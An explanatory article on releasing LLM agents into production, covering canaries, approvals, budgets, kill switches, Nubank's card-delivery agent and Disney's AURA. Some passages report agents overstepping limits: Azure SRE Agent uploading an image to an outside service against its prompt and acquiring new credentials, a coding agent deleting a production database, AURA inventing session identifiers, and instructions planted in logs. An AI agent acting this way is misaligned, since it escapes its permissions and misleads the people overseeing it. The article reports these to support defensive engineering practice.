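# Releasing LLM agents into production: read-only tools, approvals, budgets, kill switches and staged rollouts

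## What changes when the software being released is an agent

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search for information and operate internal systems. Releasing an agent into production means letting it work on real requests that involve real data, money and customers. The practices for doing this draw heavily on the methods engineers already had for releasing software gradually and stopping it when it goes wrong. Those methods need some adapting because an agent chooses its steps only as it runs, and some of its actions cannot be undone.

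### The loop

*Agent loop*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes a small repair to a program's authentication code. The model, Claude, first runs the program's tests, and three fail. On the second turn it reads the faulty code and the tests. On the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth it reports the fix and requests no further action, so the loop ends. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance; after each turn, the surrounding software adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which picks the next step. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for its Copilot command-line agent, where each pass through the loop is one call to the model that includes all earlier tool calls and their results.

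An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, in a loop, until a task ends. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a database query, a refund or a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs the tool calls and enforces limits. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the start until it finishes, fails or hands over to a person.

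The loop runs until the model stops requesting tools, unless developers set a limit. Anthropic lets them cap the number of turns or the money spent, but either cap can end a run before the work is finished. In the example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit, while a cap of three would have allowed the repair but ended the run with an error and no closing message. Strands Agents, another toolkit, also lets developers limit tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cancel a run from outside the loop.

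### Why a release is harder to judge

With most ordinary software, a tester can reproduce a failure by replaying the input. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, points out that an agent may take a different path each time. A model's output is usually partly random, and every tool result changes what the model reads next, so a different search term on the first turn can lead to different tools by the fifth. One successful test is therefore weak evidence, and the team has to run the same task many times and measure how often it goes well. Even then, the team can miss rare failures. If an agent takes a harmful path in one run out of 1,000, a team that does 500 independent runs has a 61 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

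An agent's failure can come from the model, the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) or a tool, and the symptom may look the same in each case. Ge and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic's Research feature, in which a lead agent hands out searches to other agents and combines what they find. Users complained that it missed easy-to-find information. The engineers could not tell whether the agents wrote poor queries, picked poor sources or ran into failing tools until they added tracing, a step-by-step record of each run in production. Because behavior depends on the model, prompt and tools together, changing any of them can break behavior that the team had already accepted. A reworded prompt, a new model or an altered tool interface is therefore in effect a release, even if the program code stays the same.

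The largest difference is that an agent's output includes tool calls, which take effect as soon as the harness runs them. Wrong text usually does its harm when somebody reads it and relies on it, which leaves some room for correction. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds. The edit in Anthropic's example is easy to reverse if the team has kept the old file. Sending a message to a customer or deleting data that has no backup is an irreversible action, meaning one that nobody can undo in time with acceptable effort and expense. A payment can also be irreversible in this sense, because a bank that could recall it in principle may be too late by the time anyone notices.

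### What web operations contributed

Flickr, the photo-sharing site, released code to production several times a day, including code for features that were still months from completion. Flickr's *Flipping Out* explains that unfinished features sat behind feature flags, settings that turn a piece of code on or off, so launching a feature meant changing one "false" to "true" in code already on the servers. "Flippers" turned features on or off for individual users. *From prototype to production*, an online lesson for developers, applies the idea to agents by putting single tools behind flags, so that one group of users gets an agent with the new refund tool while everyone else keeps the old agent.

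Flickr also ran what it called dark launches. Kitchen Soap's *Convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012) describes how the new code made all its calls to the back-end systems, then discarded the data without showing it to the user. Engineers raised or lowered the share of traffic that took part, to test whether the systems could bear the load. Shadow mode, the equivalent for agents, tests the quality of decisions. The agent runs on real requests, and the harness logs its outputs without anyone using them. Discarding those outputs does not undo changes the agent made while producing them, a problem Flickr's dark launches mostly avoided. An agent in shadow mode therefore needs simulated tools or tools that cannot write to live systems.

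In a canary release, the team sends a small share of users to the new version and widens the share as confidence grows. If problems appear, it sends them back to the old version. *Canary Release* (2014) traces the name to the caged birds that miners took underground to warn them of toxic gas, and cites Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* for a description of the technique. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds a comparison between the part of the service with the change, called the canary, and the rest, called the control. Exposing only a small share of traffic limits the damage. If a defective version fails 20 percent of requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent.

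That calculation treats all failures as about equally bad, which is reasonable for web pages that fail to load. It is a poor guide for an agent allowed to delete things, because one deletion inside the 5 percent can be as ruinous as one outside it. A canary reduces how often a bad release can act, but not how much damage each action can do. Google also observes that a canary needs less traffic when the requests are more alike. Agents tend to receive very mixed requests, so their canaries must run longer or cover one kind of request at a time.

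### What electronic trading contributed

Trading firms used software that took actions well before LLM agents existed. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to the markets to block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The best-known failure to block such orders came less than two years later.

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares, began installing new code on its order router in stages on July 27, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. The missed server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the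 flag that had activated it. On August 1, orders carrying the flag activated the old code. Knight had moved its counter of completed shares in 2005 without retesting it, so the server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, which led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million as a result. An internal system had emailed staff 97 times about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

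The Knight case is useful because the firm nominally had many safeguards. It rolled out the software in stages, but had no adequate check comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not linked to the software that sent the orders. The main risk monitor depended on a person watching a screen and already knowing the limits. The attempted rollback restored only half of a release, so the old code became active again while incoming orders still carried the flag with its new meaning. A partial rollback can leave an agent's prompts, tools and settings mismatched in the same way.

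At an SEC roundtable in October 2012, almost everyone supported a "kill switch" for runaway trading, but they meant different things by it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). The main proposal was for exchanges to cap a firm's trades over a period and suspend the firm automatically if it exceeded the cap. Jamil Nazrali of the investment firm Citadel wanted each firm to have a manual switch for its own orders. Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade thought automatic switches could be more harmful than manual ones, because they are also software and can malfunction.

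The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires both automatic limits and a kill switch. Firms must set limits on orders and positions before they deploy a trading algorithm. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and must know which algorithm sent each one. Cancellation doesn't reverse orders that have already been executed, and stopping an agent likewise doesn't undo the actions it has completed.

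### The practices, in the order a team meets them

The order below is approximate, and a team may well return to an earlier practice whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

| Practice | What it is | The failure it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Task contract | A written statement of what the agent may do, with which tools, when it must hand over and what counts as success | The agent takes on work that nobody meant to give it |
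| Narrow first task slice | A task slice is a part of the traffic that consists of one kind of task, such as card-delivery questions, which the team releases and measures separately | A good average hides one kind of request that the agent handles badly |
| Read-only tools | Tools whose credentials let the agent look at data but not change anything | A wrong guess alters or destroys data |
| Approval gate | A point where the harness holds an action until a person or an automated check allows it | An irreversible action goes through on the model's output alone |
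| Budget | A limit on a run's tokens, money, time, tool calls or changes, which the harness enforces | A loop that never finishes keeps spending or keeps acting |
| Kill switch | A control outside the model that stops one agent or all agents from acting | Staff can see the damage happening and cannot halt it |
| Checkpoints and idempotent actions | A checkpoint is a saved record of a run's progress from which it can resume; an idempotent action has the same effect whether the agent requests it once or several times | A crash wastes hours of work, or a resumed run pays the same refund twice |
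| Release manifest | The list of exact versions (model, prompts, tools, settings, policies) that make up one release | Quality drops and nobody can tell which change did it |
| Shadow mode | Running the agent on real requests while logging its outputs and not using them | Customers are the first to meet the agent's mistakes |
| Canary against a baseline | A release to a small share of traffic, which the team widens only if its measurements hold up against the baseline: the earlier version, or the process without an agent | A defect reaches everyone at once, or a worse release passes for a better one |
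| Rollback | Returning traffic to an earlier release | Users go on suffering while engineers look for the cause |

### How much of this anyone has tested

*From prototype to production* recommends much of this, including a canary release to 5 percent of traffic, followed by 25, 50 and 100 percent. It gives no deployment data to support these instructions, and the research literature does not fill the gap. Ge and colleagues identified 570 separate contributions to the engineering of agents in the 355 papers and recorded the strongest setting in which each had been evaluated. They counted 517 with some direct evaluation. For 464 of those, the strongest evidence came from benchmarks, controlled experiments, simulations, historical data or other bounded settings. Only 37 had evidence from beyond such settings, with 14 drawing on real engineering work and 23 on production use, observation over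 time or independent replication, so fewer than 23 may have production evidence.

Testing appears in 215 of the papers, and maintenance, the stage that includes releases, monitoring and rollback, appears in 49. Maintenance has the highest share of evidence from real settings of any stage, but its nine contributions in the top category come from seven studies. Some of that evidence is also narrow. Wink, a system that inserts guidance when an agent goes astray, was tested in a 15-day comparison on live traffic, but its measure of recovery covered only the next 15 steps, not whether the agent finished the task correctly. Ge and colleagues cite a paper by Ponduru that recommends the full sequence of replay, sandbox, canary, independent review and wider release, with criteria for rollback, but they note that the sequence's effectiveness has yet to be evaluated.

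These counts describe published research, not what companies know. The main analysis excludes 1,043 relevant preprints because it covers only papers with evidence of publication or acceptance, and it treats companies' engineering reports as background. Much of what is known about agents in production comes from those reports and from accounts of incidents. These sources are close to the events, but they seldom have a control group, and companies choose which of their own failures to describe.

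## Nubank's card-delivery agent: one narrow task, given more tools in steps

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, had 142.6 million customers by November 2026, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Nubank vê lucro crescer para R$ 1,1 bilhão* (2026). One of their most common support questions is "Where is my card?" Nubank's engineers built an agent to handle only this question. The first version could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Over the next ten versions, the engineers gave it access to delivery records, a way to detect frustrated customers and the ability to send a new card. They also published the scores they used to reject weak versions and the results among customers. All of these figures come from the bank itself.

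### The task contract

Customers usually ask about a card they have ordered, either their first or a replacement for one that expired, broke or went missing. The agent follows a set routine in which it greets the customer, frames the case, retrieves the tracking data and compares the delivery status with the expected date. It then asks questions based on the type of address, since a parcel for an apartment building may be with the concierge. If none of this resolves the case, it offers to reissue the card.

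The agent has three tools for this work. Two are read-only. One of these retrieves the customer's identity, address and account details, and the other retrieves the tracking status and any confirmation of delivery. The third tool orders a replacement card. The agent transfers the conversation to a person when the request falls outside its routine, it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or it has low confidence in its proposed answer.

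A task contract puts these terms in one place, so that engineers, testers and support managers can work from the same text. For the card-delivery agent, a short contract could look like this:

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Find out where a customer's card is and guide the case to a resolution |
| Outside the task | Every other request, such as a question about a credit limit |
| May read | The customer's profile and the delivery record of the card |
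| May change | One thing: order a replacement card, to the same address or a new one |
| Order of work | Retrieve the delivery record before answering; compare it with the expected date; ask the questions that fit the address; offer a replacement only if the case is still open |
| Before a replacement | The customer confirms the address on file, or gives a full new address with at least one detail that helps the courier; no other replacement is recent |
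| Hand over to a person | The request is outside the routine, the data is unavailable, confidence is low, or the customer is frustrated |
| Success | The agent checked the right data, handled any replacement correctly and resolved the case briefly, and the customer did not need a person |

Nubank's engineers made some of these terms precise only after studying conversations that had been graded wrongly under a looser rule. Their first instructions for checking whether the agent had collected an address were about 12 lines long, and an automated grader using them marked the agent down even when the customer only wanted to track a card or had already confirmed the address on file. Under the final instructions, which are about 80 lines long, the grader first checks whether the customer needs a new card, whether it is a physical card, and whether it is going to a different address. If all three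 are true, the agent must ask for the street, number, city, state and postal code, plus a detail such as the apartment number or a landmark. Asking vaguely for the "full address" counts as a failure.

Before a harness can enforce these terms, developers still need to define "recent" as a number of days and choose a measurable sign of low confidence. The threshold for low confidence can also differ by tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* advises developers to state when the agent should stop, which actions are unsafe and when it may hand back to the user. In its shopping example, the agent should check with the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before a payment than before a search. By the same reasoning, a card-delivery agent that is slightly unsure should look up the tracking record without asking, but ask before it orders a card.

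A model can still break a written contract. Gupta and Braithwaite write on Nubank's engineering blog that the agent originally had to check the card's status, verify the address and order the new card in three separate tool calls. It often invented the sequence or failed partway through. The engineers replaced the three calls with one composite tool, whose ordinary code carries out the steps in order. The model now decides only whether to use the tool. This also prevents some dangerous mistakes, such as ordering a card without verifying the address. The tool is less flexible than separate calls, so a person has to handle unusual cases that need a different sequence.

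### From V0 to V10

The first version of Nubank's agent, V0, could search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person. It could explain how card delivery works in general, but it couldn't find a particular customer's card.

The next versions added a structured routine, based on the bank's standard operating procedures, and tools for tracking deliveries and retrieving customer data. These tools were read-only, so a mistake at this stage could mislead a customer but could not change an account. Nubank then had the agent detect frustration and transfer customers to a person earlier. It next let the agent reissue cards by itself, so the most common route to a resolution no longer needed staff. Further changes set priorities among the tools and limited answer length.

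The engineers say they made each change in response to failures in offline tests, which used recorded or simulated conversations without live customers. The sequence was also cautious, because the team could observe how the agent interpreted delivery records before those interpretations could trigger an order, and the agent had a better way to hand over before it could do anything irreversible.

Each variant started with 1 percent of traffic, and Nubank widened the share in steps while watching error rates, transfers to staff and two measures of success, the transactional net promoter score (tNPS) and the self-service rate. The tNPS comes from a survey after a conversation that asks customers whether they would recommend the service. It is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which the customer completes the case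 with the agent without asking for a person.

Starting small limits the damage well here because no single mistake is ruinous. A needless replacement wastes one of the bank's cards and may leave the customer waiting for a new one to arrive. But such a small share produces few survey answers, so small differences between versions take longer to detect.

Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) examined four of the deployed versions in more detail in *Screen Before You Serve*, a later paper from Nubank and the testing company Guardrails AI. They numbered these versions separately, from 1 to 4. For each version, a language model graded 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones on five checks. The failure score is the average share of checks failed.

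| Version | Model | Main change | Failure score, real customers | Failure score, simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.1 | Tools for questions about a customer's own delivery | 0.408 | 0.331 |
| 2 | GPT-4.1 | Choice between cards; guard against recent duplicate replacements | 0.437 | 0.556 |
| 3 | GPT-5.1 | Prompt rules for routing, personal answers and brevity | 0.363 | 0.338 |
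| 4 | GPT-5.2 | Tools to retrieve and update the registered delivery address | 0.297 | 0.303 |

Version 2 did worse than version 1 with real customers, and the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. Releasing it may still have been reasonable, though a team that decided purely on the average score would have had to reject it. The average gives a long-winded answer the same weight as a mishandled replacement, and none of the five checks covers duplicate cards specifically. The guard prevents a more serious kind of mistake and brings the reissue tool closer to being idempotent, since an accidental repeat of a recent request no longer sends another card.

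Version 4 had the lowest failure score even though it gained a second tool that changes data. It also ran on a newer model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new tools from that of the model. To test whether an extra permission is safe, a team would have to change only that permission.

### Calibrating the judges

The survey is a poor guide to daily work on a prompt. Gupta and Braithwaite say that ordinary satisfaction surveys have low response rates and arrive days late. Nubank therefore also has a language model, called a judge, grade every conversation against fixed pass-or-fail criteria. The five criteria for card delivery cover how the agent handles replacements, how it collects addresses, how it uses delivery data, whether it is brief, and whether its answer fully resolves the case.

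To test the judges, Nubank had three operations analysts label sample conversations and explain their verdicts, and it used the majority verdict. The analysts labeled 888 examples for the replacement check but only 90 for the address check. An optimization program called GEPA then used their explanations to rewrite the judges' instructions over about 500 rounds, and the engineers measured accuracy on the 30 percent of examples they had held back.

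The judge for replacements agreed with the analysts 82.0 percent of the time, up from 77.8 percent with the handwritten instructions. The judge for delivery data agreed 73.0 percent of the time, up from 58.1 percent. Both did better than always giving the more common verdict, which would have scored 51.1 and 56.6 percent, but the delivery-data judge was still wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

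The address judge scored higher, at 88.9 percent, but always giving the more common verdict would score 77.8 percent. These scores are based on 27 conversations, 30 percent of the 90 examples, so the judge got 24 verdicts right and the simple rule would get 21. Nubank reports a margin of zero because the judge was equally accurate in all five repeated runs. That margin measures the judge's consistency across runs, not how accurate it would be on another 27 conversations.

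The optimized instructions also increased agreement between models. On the replacement check, agreement between GPT-4.1 and its smaller version rose from 0.00 to 0.745, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer instructions evidently leave less open to interpretation, although two models can agree on a wrong verdict.

An imperfect judge can still rank two versions correctly, but it makes the difference between them look smaller. Suppose the judge gives the right verdict with probability *a*, for good and bad conversations alike, and the true failure rate is *p*. The measured failure rate is then

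*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*p*.

The measured difference between two versions is therefore the true difference multiplied by 2*a* − 1. With an accuracy of 73 percent, the factor is 0.46, so a real improvement of 10 points shows up as 4.6 points, and the team needs more conversations to distinguish it from noise. More conversations do not help if the judge makes different mistakes on different versions, for example because it is too lenient toward the style of a newer model. The gate can then favor the worse version.

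### Offline scores as a release gate

A version goes to live customers only if its offline scores match or beat those of the current release. Across V0 to V10, lower offline failure rates were associated with higher customer satisfaction. V8 and V10 had the largest reductions in offline failures, roughly 20 to 25 points, and the largest satisfaction gains, with V10 37 points above V0. V6 barely improved offline and had almost no gain in satisfaction.

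This is good evidence for the gate, with some limits. Both measures could have risen over time because the team was improving everything at once. V6 counts against that explanation, since it was a later version but improved on neither measure. The engineers also fix the failures that their judges flag, so an agent can score better with the judges without serving customers better. Satisfaction surveys are a useful check on this because they don't involve the judges.

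Nubank used the offline scores to exclude unpromising variants before they reached customers. The excluded variants never received satisfaction scores, so the record can't show how many of them were good. A team could estimate that number by occasionally releasing a rejected but harmless variant to 1 percent of traffic. Bad versions can also get through, as Anthropic found when its offline tests missed a fault in Claude Code.

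Satisfaction also doesn't rise at a fixed rate as offline scores improve. Satisfaction with Nubank's debt-management agent rose 40 points while judged failures fell only 3.5 points. For its credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15.0 and 11.3 points, and satisfaction rose 4.5 points. Each agent has its own checks, so a threshold that works for one may not work for another.

Another weakness of testing with recorded conversations is that the recorded customer cannot answer if a new version of the agent asks a different question. Alcobaça and colleagues therefore used a simulator called Snowglobe, in which a language model plays the customer and invents plausible tool results. The agent can order a replacement card in a simulation without anyone sending a real card, and a batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes.

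The simulated customers were not very lifelike. They typed a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and seven domain experts correctly identified 70 percent of the simulated transcripts they were shown. The simulator's ranking of the four deployed versions nevertheless had the best and worst in the right places and swapped only the middle two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation high, at 0.74, but four versions are too few to establish it. Four of the 24 possible orderings match the real order at least this well, so a random ranking would do so one time in six. A simpler simulator, without Snowglobe's scenario planning, ranked the best version last, which is a reason to validate any simulator before relying on it to decide releases.

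The simulator was more clearly useful during work on Card Management, a broader agent that replaced the card-delivery agent, because the engineers could identify failed prompt revisions without having to test them on customers. They wanted to reduce needless transfers to staff, which the starting version made in 22.4 percent of simulated conversations. Revising its prompt by hand raised the figure to 34.0 percent, and revising a second design by hand also made that design worse. A fifth version, with a prompt revised using simulated examples, lowered the figure to 16.0 percent.

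Nubank spent 212 days on ten versions of the card-delivery agent and 22 days on five versions of Card Management, which is 4.8 times faster per version. The speedup isn't due to simulation alone, because Card Management began with the earlier agent's prompts and tools. The simulator replaces every tool that changes data, so it can't reveal a slow order system or a card replacement that goes through twice. Those faults can appear only in tests of the real tools or in the live release.

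### Moving from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

Two of the ten card-delivery variants compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. When the engineers first switched to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's data before it answered. The prompt had never included an instruction to do this lookup. GPT-4.1 had inferred from the context that it needed to check a card's record to answer a question about the card, while GPT-5 followed the instructions as written. The stronger model could therefore give a fluent answer about delivery times without checking the customer's own delivery.

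The engineers fixed this with a single instruction that required the agent to call a tool before giving any answer that depended on the customer's data. The GPT-5 version then failed less often on every check except brevity and did better with customers. Gupta and Braithwaite summarize the change by saying that newer models "assume a lot less".

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* gave a similar warning about GPT-4.1, which Nubank had found less literal than GPT-5. OpenAI said there that GPT-4.1 inferred unstated rules less readily than earlier models. It also describes the 2026 model GPT-5.5 as taking prompts literally, and recommends that developers define success criteria and stopping rules.

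An old prompt can also push for something the new model already does. The makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, had told earlier models to be thorough and gather the full picture before replying. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, the same passage made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks that needed no search, and Cursor's team had to soften it. Nubank's prompt had the opposite fault, leaving out something the old model had supplied. Each prompt suited the older model, and only a test with the new one could reveal the mismatch.

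Staying on the old model is only a temporary fix at best, because OpenAI retires models on announced dates and then stops accepting requests for them. Nubank keeps separate baselines for each model and runs its full set of offline tests before any switch. If every case requires the delivery record, the harness can also retrieve it before the model's first turn. This is more reliable than adding another instruction to the prompt, because no model can skip the lookup.

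Alcobaça and colleagues later tested 29 configurations of Card Management in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, looking for a model with openly available weights to replace GPT-5.2. The tests showed that their choice, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, failed the information-retrieval check in 35.2 percent of conversations, against 2.4 percent for GPT-5.2. It did better on other checks, so the engineers revised the prompt until this weakness shrank, then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions live on separate groups of customers. The self-service rate rose by 8.8 points. Satisfaction fell by 1.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 4.0 to a rise of 1.6, so the test rules out a large loss but not a small one.

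### What the gains are gains over

Nubank has reported live results for five agents, all in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the other figures, estimates how far below human staff each comparison version stood. It subtracts the satisfaction gain from the final gap to human staff.

| Agent | Satisfaction gain | Self-service gain | Gap to human staff | Implied gap before the gain |
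|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 | −47 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 | −63.6 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 | −11.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 | −39.4 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 | −18.5 |

The 37-point gain for card delivery is relative to V0, which could not look up a card. It supports the claim that an agent with delivery data and the power to act serves customers much better than one that searches help articles, but it does not compare the agent with human support for the same customers. Because routines, tools, models and prompts changed across the versions, the total gain also does not show how much the power to reissue cards contributed.

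The last column suggests that the size of a gain depends heavily on the starting point. The credit-limit agent has the smallest gain, yet it ends closer to human staff than the card-delivery agent does. The debt-management agent has the largest gain but still ends 23.6 points below staff. It has to compare repayment plans and talk to people who are behind on a loan, and Nubank considers this the hardest of the five tasks.

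The gap between the agent and human staff is a weak measure, because nobody assigned customers to them at random. Staff receive the cases the agent gives up on, which are likely to be harder and to involve more annoyed customers. This lowers the staff's scores and makes the agent look better by comparison. The reported gaps also cannot all be on the same scale. In a live test with about 2,000 survey answers, Alcobaça and colleagues found Card Management 36.7 points ahead of the older card-delivery agent. If Card Management is 1.1 points below human staff, the card-delivery agent should be about 38 points below them, but Nubank reports a gap of 10. A likely explanation is that the live test included requests the card-delivery agent was never built for, or that the two comparisons used different groups of staff and cases.

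Handing over more conversations can raise an agent's satisfaction score without helping anyone. Suppose 60 percent of customers have easy cases and give the agent a score of 50, while the other 40 percent have difficult cases and give it −10. The overall score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−10) = 26. If the agent transfers all the difficult cases early, and those surveys count toward the staff's score, the agent's score rises to 50. The staff's score probably falls, which narrows the gap between them further. Nubank's frustration detection tends to raise the agent's score in the same way, because it transfers the customers most likely to leave a bad rating.

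This cannot be the main explanation for card delivery, because the self-service rate rose by 29 points alongside satisfaction. The agent was completing many more cases. Self-service also rose for debt management, credit limits and card management. It fell by 1.5 points for the product explainer, which Nubank attributes to temporary failures in requests to the model. That drop is too small to account for most of the 12.3-point gain in satisfaction. A team that reported only satisfaction could not rule out this explanation.

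Even together, the two measures miss some of what matters to the bank. A customer who receives an unnecessary second card may be satisfied and never ask for a person. A fairer test would randomly assign customers to the agent or to human staff at the start of the conversation, and keep them in that group even if they were later transferred. It would then compare satisfaction, repeat contacts and the number of cards sent across all customers in each group. Transferring difficult cases would no longer improve the agent's results, and unnecessary replacements would count against it.

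## Read-only agents on a recommender platform and at scientific instruments

Nubank's first card-delivery agent, V0, could do little harm because its abilities were so limited. But an agent can be much more useful than V0 without permission to change anything. Much of the work of running a large computer system is finding out what went wrong, mostly by reading logs and comparing figures. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a group of agents that look for faults in the recommender systems of two streaming platforms at the Walt Disney Company. These systems choose which films and series to show each viewer.

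### From viewing sessions to a code change

Teams usually judge a recommender by averages, such as how often viewers click on its recommendations. These averages can improve even while children's profiles in one region receive promotions for horror films. AURA searches for such failures in records of individual viewing sessions that a language model has already judged good or bad.

In the first stage, agents and engineers' queries pick out groups of sessions that seem to share a problem. In the second, agents diagnose the problems. No model can read hundreds of thousands of sessions at once, so agents classify them in batches, merge overlapping categories and study a sample from each category worth pursuing. Another agent checks the findings against the sampled sessions. In the third stage, agents read the recommender's code and training pipeline and link each finding to a component, such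 as a ranking model that gives too much weight to popularity. In the fourth, one model writes a code change, a second model evaluates it, and an ordinary program checks that the files mentioned in the change exist. The result is a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer reviews before it becomes part of the product.

The agents have read-only access to data lakes, large stores of records kept for analysis. They write code only in a cloned repository, a separate copy where a bad edit cannot affect the running service. A named engineer owns each change that ships and can dismiss a finding. Engineers start the training runs and A/B tests themselves.

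### What AURA got right and wrong

The upstream judge marked 18,901 of 96,801 sessions as bad on the family-oriented Platform A, and 4,154 of 101,594 on Platform B, which has a general audience. The two rates are not comparable because each platform's judge has its own instructions. On both platforms, the most common failure was recommending the wrong genre.

Kim and colleagues had two language models grade AURA's output against 25 pass-or-fail criteria. After several rounds of repairs, the score rose from 15 to 23 on Platform A and from 17 to 24 on Platform B. One simple repair addressed the agents' tendency to exaggerate the severity of problems. Their prompt had left out the share of sessions affected, and adding that figure fixed the fault on both platforms. As with Nubank's judges, the engineers repaired what the graders flagged, so the scores are better evidence that they fixed known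 faults than that the diagnoses are correct. There has not yet been an independent human audit.

AURA has not yet shown that it can do the harder task of repairing a recommender. It proposed two changes to the ranking model to address the genre problem on Platform B. Neither improved the ranking for the 1,911 affected sessions, and overall measures stayed within 0.1 percent of the existing system. The staged process worked as intended, because the engineers learned this from an offline test and no viewer received a useless change.

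The checks also caught serious errors in the evidence. In one early run, AURA supported its findings with 904 invented session identifiers, some attached to plausible collection names such as "Top 15 Today". A program now deletes any identifier that was not in the input. Another check catches proposed code changes that refer to nonexistent files. These checks are reliable and easy to run, but they only confirm that a session or file exists, so an engineer still has to open the session to see whether it supports the claim.

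### Enforcing read-only access

Microsoft's experience with Azure SRE Agent is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone to stop an agent from changing anything. The agent investigates outages in systems on Microsoft's cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running). During testing, it had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for viewing images. According to Microsoft, it found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the test image there. The network allowed the upload even though the prompt had prohibited it.

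Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, reach the same conclusion from their work at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. They write that prompts can describe constraints but cannot enforce them, because the model may misread or misapply them. The enforcement has to come from something the model cannot alter, and a team can provide it in several places:

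- **The database.** The agent logs in with a role that has permission to select records but not to insert, update or delete them. If the model writes a deletion command, the database refuses it. The team also has to check which stored functions the role can call, since some functions run with their owner's permissions and can write.
- **The API.** An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and its access tokens often have separate scopes for reading and writing. Atlassian, for example, has one scope for reading work items in Jira, its project-tracking product, and another for changing them. A setup guide in Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog links to a page that preselects every scope, so a team that wants a read-only agent has to remove the write scopes itself.
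- **The workspace.** The agent works on a copy, as AURA does. Du and colleagues also suggest Bubblewrap, a Linux program that shows a process only selected folders. The experiment's inputs can be read-only, with a separate folder for output.
- **Other credentials.** A read-only role is of little use if the agent can find a more powerful password nearby, as happened before the database deletion of April 2026. Azure SRE Agent even acquired a new credential. When its access to GitHub expired, it read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens. Microsoft has since moved credentials outside the agent's environment. The agent's tools receive a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with a real credential for one operation at one destination.

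A permission level called "Reader" can still allow changes. Azure SRE Agent has two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, both include a role that lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings, so a Reader agent could silence an alarm during an outage. It can also ask an administrator to lend it their permissions for a single operation. Conversely, the agent has to use its tool for write commands to run one query that only retrieves cost data, because of the type of web request the query uses. Before relying on a read-only setup, a team should log in with the agent's own credentials, attempt a harmless change and confirm that the system refuses it.

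### What a read-only agent can still do

The uploaded screenshot shows that an agent can leak data it has no permission to change. In another case, Azure SRE Agent found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The password was then in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. An attacker can also plant instructions in a log or document that the agent reads. The main defense is to allow outgoing connections only to approved destinations. Microsoft leaves outgoing access unrestricted by default but recommends routing it through a controlled network in production.

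Read-only queries can also slow down a live service. A query that scans every order in a shop's database takes capacity away from customers who are trying to pay. AURA avoids this by reading from data lakes. Other teams can use a separate copy of the database, set a time limit on each query and limit how many run at once.

Model calls also cost money, and read-only access doesn't stop an agent from making them repeatedly. AURA's run on Platform A cost about $349, of which $321 went on judging individual sessions, at about a third of a cent each. At that rate, judging a million sessions would cost around $3,300.

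Some calls that appear to be reads have side effects. Fetching a message can mark it as read, and opening a single-use link can disable it, so the team has to check what each call does to the system behind it.

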